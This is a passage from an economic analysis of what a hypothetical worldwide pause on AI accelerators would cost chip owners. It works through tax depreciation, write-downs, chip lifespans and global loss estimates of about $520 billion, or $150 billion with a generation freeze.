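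CoreWeave would also save a lot by canceling orders. It plans capital spending of $37 to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. But it would have had to borrow most of that money, so the savings would not pay the interest on its existing loans. In November it ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). If it kept to that during a pause, any new loan would need collateral, and most of what it owns is GPUs that it would not be allowed to run.

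### Tax

American companies keep separate depreciation schedules for their accounts and their tax returns. A July 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of most new equipment from taxable income in the year they put it into service. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company with enough profit saves $8,400 in tax that year on a new $40,000 chip. It has nothing left to deduct for the chip in later years, but it still records $6,667 of depreciation a year in its accounts.

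If such a chip stood idle, the depreciation in the accounts would therefore save its owner no tax. The owner would avoid $2,520 of tax on the missing $12,000, and so would lose $9,480 in cash a year. A write-down would bring no tax refund either. The accounts would show a $16,100 write-down as a loss of about $12,700 after tax, but the $3,400 difference is only a reduction in the tax the company had expected to pay in future.

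Chips put into service in 2024 qualified for an immediate deduction of only 60%, so their owners may still have some deductions left. A business continues to claim these while equipment is temporarily idle, according to Publication 946, the Internal Revenue Service's guide to depreciation. But equipment counts as being in service only when it is ready and available for use, so if a chip arrived during the pause and nobody was allowed to switch it on, its owner might not be able to start claiming deductions until the pause ended.

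Canceling purchases also forfeits their tax deductions, so a profitable company can pay up to 21 cents more tax that year for every dollar of equipment it doesn't buy. If Alphabet canceled $25.7 billion of purchases, the lost deductions could raise its tax by up to $5.4 billion, while lower earnings would reduce it by about $1.6 billion. With the full $5.4 billion increase, free cash flow would be about $5.3 billion instead of $9.1 billion. The true figure would probably be between the two, because most buildings do not qualify for the deduction.

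Company accounts already show the amounts. Alphabet (2025) noted in its third-quarter results that the new rules had affected its operating cash flow. Meta paid $2.0 billion in cash income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier, although its pre-tax profit had risen slightly. The law is probably one reason for the drop. A company that stopped buying chips would lose some of that tax benefit just as its income fell.

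CoreWeave gains less from the rule because it has no profit to deduct the cost from. It can carry unused deductions forward, but they would not help it pay interest during a pause.

### Would investors look past the charges?

Investors often ignore large one-off charges. Meta's operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter of 2026 after a legal charge. Without the charge, it would have been about $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua, or roughly 11% more than a year earlier. Companies encourage this by publishing adjusted results. For the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported an adjusted operating profit of $128 million and a net loss of $626 million. A write-down during a pause would be easy to exclude in the same way, because it would be unusual, non-cash and caused by a government order.

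Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025 are unclear evidence of how investors react to a large non-cash charge. Meta recorded a non-cash tax charge of almost $16 billion, and its net income fell by 83% to $2.7 billion. Its shares dropped by about 11% the day after it reported these results. But Fortune (2025) plays down the tax charge and gives more attention to Meta's plan, announced at the same time, to spend even more on AI. Investors may well have ignored the charge and sold the shares because of the spending.

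During a pause, there would be good reason to ignore the size of a write-down, because it depends heavily on how a company groups its assets. Ignoring depreciation altogether would not be reasonable. If a chip still reaches the end of its economic life on its original date, its owner will have to replace it after fewer working years, which will cost cash. Adding depreciation back to earnings makes more sense if a generation freeze preserves the chip's remaining years.

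The missing income is a real loss under any accounting method. If Alphabet lost $7.5 billion of pre-tax income a quarter, it would lose about $24 billion a year after tax, or $48 billion over a two-year pause. Investors who trusted the restart date might lower the company's value by roughly that amount. If they thought the income would never return, and valued it at 25 times yearly earnings, the reduction would be about $600 billion. Investors' expectations of how long the pause would last could therefore affect the company's value far more than the depreciation schedule.

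Changes in the value of Alphabet's investments could also hide the effect of idle chips on its net income. Alphabet reported $135.8 billion of net gains on securities in the first half of 2026, ten times its depreciation. At the end of June it held $131.5 billion of securities that do not trade on public markets. Its investments include a stake in Anthropic, which would probably lose value in a pause. A 10% write-down of the non-traded securities would cost $13 billion, more than the estimated loss from a quarter of idle accelerators.

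Microsoft has less of this exposure, even though it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It records the stake by a method that does not follow OpenAI's market value, and at the end of June it carried all the investments it records this way at a total of only $12 billion.

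## How much of a pause's cost comes from lost chip life?

Lost chip life accounts for about three-quarters of the example chip owner's loss in a two-year idling-only pause. The rest comes from the delay in receiving the remaining income. If such a pause began in January 2027 and chips last six years, the world's chip owners would lose very roughly $520 billion. A perfect generation freeze would reduce that to about $150 billion.

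### One loss counted three times

Someone adding up the cost of the pause for the example chip might list $21,840 of lost income, $13,333 of depreciation and a $16,100 write-down. The total is about $51,300, which is more than the chip's original price and far more than the $29,600 it was worth when the pause began.

Lost income, the write-down and depreciation describe the same loss, so adding them together overstates the cost of a pause. A chip is worth only the income it will bring, so losing that income reduces its value by the same amount. The whole loss is the $21,840 of lost income, which is worth about $19,000 at the start of the pause when discounted at 10% a year. The write-down measures this loss from the chip's book value, which was about $2,900 lower than its market value. Depreciation spreads out the $40,000 that the owner has already spent and would have recorded as an expense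 even without a pause.

A correct sum for the owner is

*loss = value without the pause − value with the pause + cost of holding the idle chip*

The chip's $12,000 a year is what remains after running costs, so the value already accounts for the owner saving those costs. If a fifth of them continued during the pause, they would add about $850 over two years and bring the loss to $19,900.

Of the fall in value, $5,100 is the cost of delay, which the owner would bear even under a perfect freeze. The other $13,900, or 73% of the total, is lost chip life. That share rises to 80% if the owner discounts future income at 7% and falls to 62% at 15.5%, because delay costs more at a higher discount rate.

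### Purchases that a pause postpones

A pause also lets companies put off buying new chips. An estimate that includes this saving should also include the income those chips would have earned.

Suppose a company planned to buy a new chip for $40,000. If the chip earned as much at each age as the example chip, with income falling by 18% a year, its income over six years would be worth about $52,800. A two-year delay saves the company about $6,900 in today's money by postponing the payment, but costs it about $9,200 by postponing the income, for a net loss of about $2,200. Counting only the postponed payment would wrongly show a gain of $6,900.

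If a chip would have earned back only its price and a normal return, the buyer's lost earnings and saved purchase price cancel out, so forgoing the purchase adds nothing to the cost of the pause. If the chip would have lost money, perhaps because a glut was coming, the pause leaves the buyer better off. A company that has already paid for its chips, or can't cancel the order, saves nothing, and its undelivered chips lose value in the same way as those it already runs.

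### What if chips are short-lived?

The critics' view of chip life affects this sum in a surprising way. The table shows the loss from a two-year pause for chips that would each earn $12,000 in the coming year but have different amounts of life left.

| Life left | Value before the pause | Loss, idling-only | Loss with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10,900 | $10,900 (100%) | $1,900 |
| 2 years | $19,000 | $19,000 (100%) | $3,300 |
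| 4 years | $29,600 | $19,000 (64%) | $5,100 |
| 6 years | $35,500 | $19,000 (54%) | $6,200 |

If the critics are right, the example chip belongs in the first row. With four years left, its owner keeps a third of its value but loses $8,100 more. A shorter life raises the share lost, but it lowers the dollar loss only if the remaining life is shorter than the pause. Any life beyond the length of the pause doesn't change the dollar loss, because the owner loses the income from the same two years.

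This comparison holds the coming year's income fixed, which is reasonable for a chip whose rent is known but less so for a new purchase. Nobody would knowingly pay $40,000 for a chip that lasted half as long unless it earned more each year. To repay its price with a 10% return, a new chip would have to earn about $19,100 in its first year if it lasted three years, or $13,500 if it lasted six. A two-year idling-only pause would then cost the owner of the three-year chip $30,300 and the owner of the six-year chip $21,500.

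Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that worries about short chip lives are partly overstated, because new data centers pay for themselves quickly. They estimate that a rack of 72 GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and brings in $6.6 to $10.1 million a year in rent. At those figures, the rack would pay for itself in less than a year, but only if customers rented it around the clock at advertised prices.

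A short chip life raises the cost of a pause only if the chip earns its money quickly. A critic who thinks chips are both short-lived and poor investments must therefore conclude that switching them off costs their owners comparatively little.

### All the world's accelerators

There seems to be no published estimate of what a pause would do to the value of the world's accelerators, so the estimate below is an original calculation. It uses data that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 on the number of AI chips sold each quarter and their prices. Sales in that data total about $10 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023, $108 billion in 2024 and $154 billion in 2025. The 2025 total leaves out most of Nvidia's and Google's fourth-quarter sales. Assuming those sales continued at the latest recorded rates raises it to about $190 billion.

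Spending on chips in 2026 has to be guessed. The computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while spending on chips rose by only about 75%, because newer chips do more per dollar. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that new computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Another 75% rise in spending, to $330 billion, therefore seems reasonable.

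These prices cover only the chips, not servers, networks or buildings, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Based on Patel and Nishball's figures, servers and networks add about a quarter to Epoch's price for an H100 and nearly half to its price for a Blackwell chip. The estimate adds 40% to all chip prices.

The other assumptions are:

- The pause begins on 1 January 2027 and switches off every accelerator.
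- Owners bought each year's chips, on average, in the middle of the year.
- A chip earns the same share of its cost as the example chip does at the same age. That is about 45% in its first year and 30% in its third, falling by 18% a year.
- A chip retires after exactly six years, or after three if the critics are right. A freeze is perfect and extends the chip's life by the length of the pause.
- Owners discount income at 10% a year, demand is normal at restart, and holding costs are zero.

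| Year bought | Chips alone | With servers and networks | Income in 2027 if there were no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | $14 billion | $3 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | $45 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $108 billion | $151 billion | $41 billion |
| 2025 | $190 billion | $266 billion | $88 billion |
| 2026 | $330 billion | $462 billion | $187 billion |

The income column is based on six-year lives. With three-year lives, the chips from 2022 and 2023 are already out of service, and those from 2024 work for only half of 2027. The next table shows what owners would lose.

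| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all accelerators before the pause | $880 billion | $470 billion |
| One-year idling-only pause | $300 billion (34%) | $270 billion (57%) |
| Two-year idling-only pause | $520 billion (59%) | $425 billion (90%) |
| One-year pause with a freeze | $80 billion (9%) | $43 billion (9%) |
| Two-year pause with a freeze | $150 billion (17%) | $82 billion (17%) |

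In a two-year idling-only pause, lost chip life accounts for 71% of the loss if chips last six years and 81% if they last three. Whether there is a freeze affects the loss much more than the disputed length of chip life does. A perfect freeze removes at least 70% of the two-year loss, while halving the assumed chip life changes it by less than a fifth.

It is uncertain which of the two columns should have the larger figures. If each chip earned just enough to repay its price, the two-year loss would be about $455 billion with three-year lives and $395 billion with six-year lives.

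The biggest uncertainty is income, because the loss is proportional to it. At October 2025 rents, the example chip would have earned a third less, and the $520 billion loss would be about $350 billion. In late 2026 the newest chips were renting for far more than assumed in the estimate, but many owners have signed long contracts at lower prices. At the five-year prices that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed with IREN, a GB200 would bring in roughly 26 to 56% of its cost each year after running costs. The estimate uses 40% for chips from 2026, which is near the middle of that range. If a contract is cheap, the customer bears some of the loss, because it goes without computing worth more than the contract price.

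The estimate of accelerator purchases used here may be too low. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts data center spending by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion in 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the cost of a new AI rack to the rack itself. If two-thirds of the $1 trillion went on accelerators and their servers, the two-year loss would be about $650 billion instead of $520 billion. But some of the money pays for ordinary servers and for buildings that will not receive chips until later.

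Prices also understate the importance of chips that cloud companies design for themselves. In Epoch's incomplete data for 2025, Google's and Amazon's chips accounted for about 31% of the computing power but only 12% of the cost. If these chips earned as much per unit of computing as other chips, total income would be up to 28% higher. Epoch's chip counts are also uncertain, with the high estimate typically twice the low one.

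Holding costs matter less, adding about $20 billion over two years if a fifth of running costs continued. Under the milder version of Buterin's proposal, which keeps a tenth of the world's computing running, owners of idle chips would together lose about a tenth less. Owners of the chips still running would gain from higher rents.

### Why the start date matters

Chips from 2026 account for 57% of the $520 billion. Because purchases have grown fast, a pause costs much more if it begins later. The same two-year idling-only pause would have cost owners about $275 billion if it had begun in January 2026. If spending rises by another 75% in 2027, a pause beginning in January 2028 would cost about $940 billion, so each month of delay during 2027 would add an average of $35 billion.

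Spending growth may slow, especially after the fall in technology shares in late 2026, but the cost of a pause would keep rising for a while even if growth stopped. If companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the loss from a pause beginning in January 2028 would still be about $720 billion, because the new chips would add to existing ones that are mostly young.

These figures assume that the pause takes buyers by surprise. If everyone knew that a two-year idling-only pause would begin in a year, a new $40,000 chip would be worth about $31,700 to its buyer. With two years' notice it would be worth $37,100, still less than its price. Owners would stop buying well before the pause, so they would have fewer young chips to lose. Some would keep buying, because a shortage of new chips would raise rents before the pause and Nvidia might cut its prices.

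Under a perfect freeze, however, a new chip switched off on its first day would still be worth about $43,600. That is more than it cost, though the buyer would do better to wait two years before paying for it.

### Carnegie's estimate of the cost of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million, or about 5.5% of its value. This looks like the most relevant published figure, but it applies to a data center that its owner has not yet built. They produced it to show governments that slow permits and grid connections drive investment away.

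The model follows the site for twelve years, with the owner replacing the chips every four years, and adds a final value equal to eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total is roughly $10 billion. A delay postpones the chip purchases as well as the income, so the owner loses no chip life.

Almost all of the cost therefore comes from receiving money later. The model uses a discount rate of about 6% a year after inflation. At that rate, receiving $10 billion one year late costs $566 million, and receiving it eighteen months late costs $837 million. The model's results are $543 million for the one-year delay and $877 million for the eighteen-month delay. They differ slightly from the simple calculation, partly because the model counts cash in whole years, so a short extra delay can push billions of dollars of purchases into the next year.

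The closest equivalent for existing chips is a pause with a perfect freeze. One year of this costs the example chip's owner 9%, mainly because the discount rate is 10% instead of 6%.

A new 100-megawatt data center brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or up to $2.4 billion a year, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures. If it were switched off for a one-year pause while better chips kept arriving, the owner would lose roughly $2.2 billion before tax, after saving on electricity and other running costs. That is about four times the cost of delaying an unbuilt site, and most of the difference comes from lost chip life.

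A delayed site can lose chip life too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies may increasingly commit to fixed delivery dates, in which case a late grid connection would leave chips sitting in warehouses. They also point out that a late site can fall behind its competitors. A worldwide pause would mostly remove that disadvantage, because the competitors' chips would be off as well.

### Depreciation in an economic model of AI

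Economic models of AI need a depreciation rate for computing hardware, and the choice can cause another kind of double counting. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, uses a rate of about 30% a year to cover both physical wear and obsolescence. In simplified form, the stock of computing power *Q* changes each year by

*new computing power bought − 0.3 × Q*

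Here *Q* is the number of operations the hardware can perform, not its resale value. An obsolete chip can perform as many operations as when it was new. The model already includes hardware progress by letting each dollar buy more computing power over time. Removing old chips from the stock because better ones exist therefore counts some of that progress twice, unless owners scrap the old chips to free electricity and space.

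As a rate of physical wear, 30% is much too high, since it would leave only about 17% of the original computing power after six years. In the study of the Titan supercomputer that GATE cites, a little over 60% of the GPUs survived that long even in the hottest positions. Epoch deducts no retired chips in its sales data, on the grounds that the effect is negligible while the stock grows so quickly. But a deduction at GATE's rate would make a stock whose new purchases grew 3.3-fold a year about a fifth smaller.

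GATE's rate, used without adjustment, would remove 45% of the world's computing power during a two-year pause with no purchases. But nearly all of the idle chips should still work when their owners switch them back on.

A figure of 30% is more plausible as the rate at which a chip's earnings fall. If a chip's income fell steadily at that rate, with no fixed retirement date, a two-year idling-only pause would cost its owner about 55% of the chip's value, compared with 64% for the example chip. A perfect freeze would cost the owner 17% for either chip, because the owner would lose only time.
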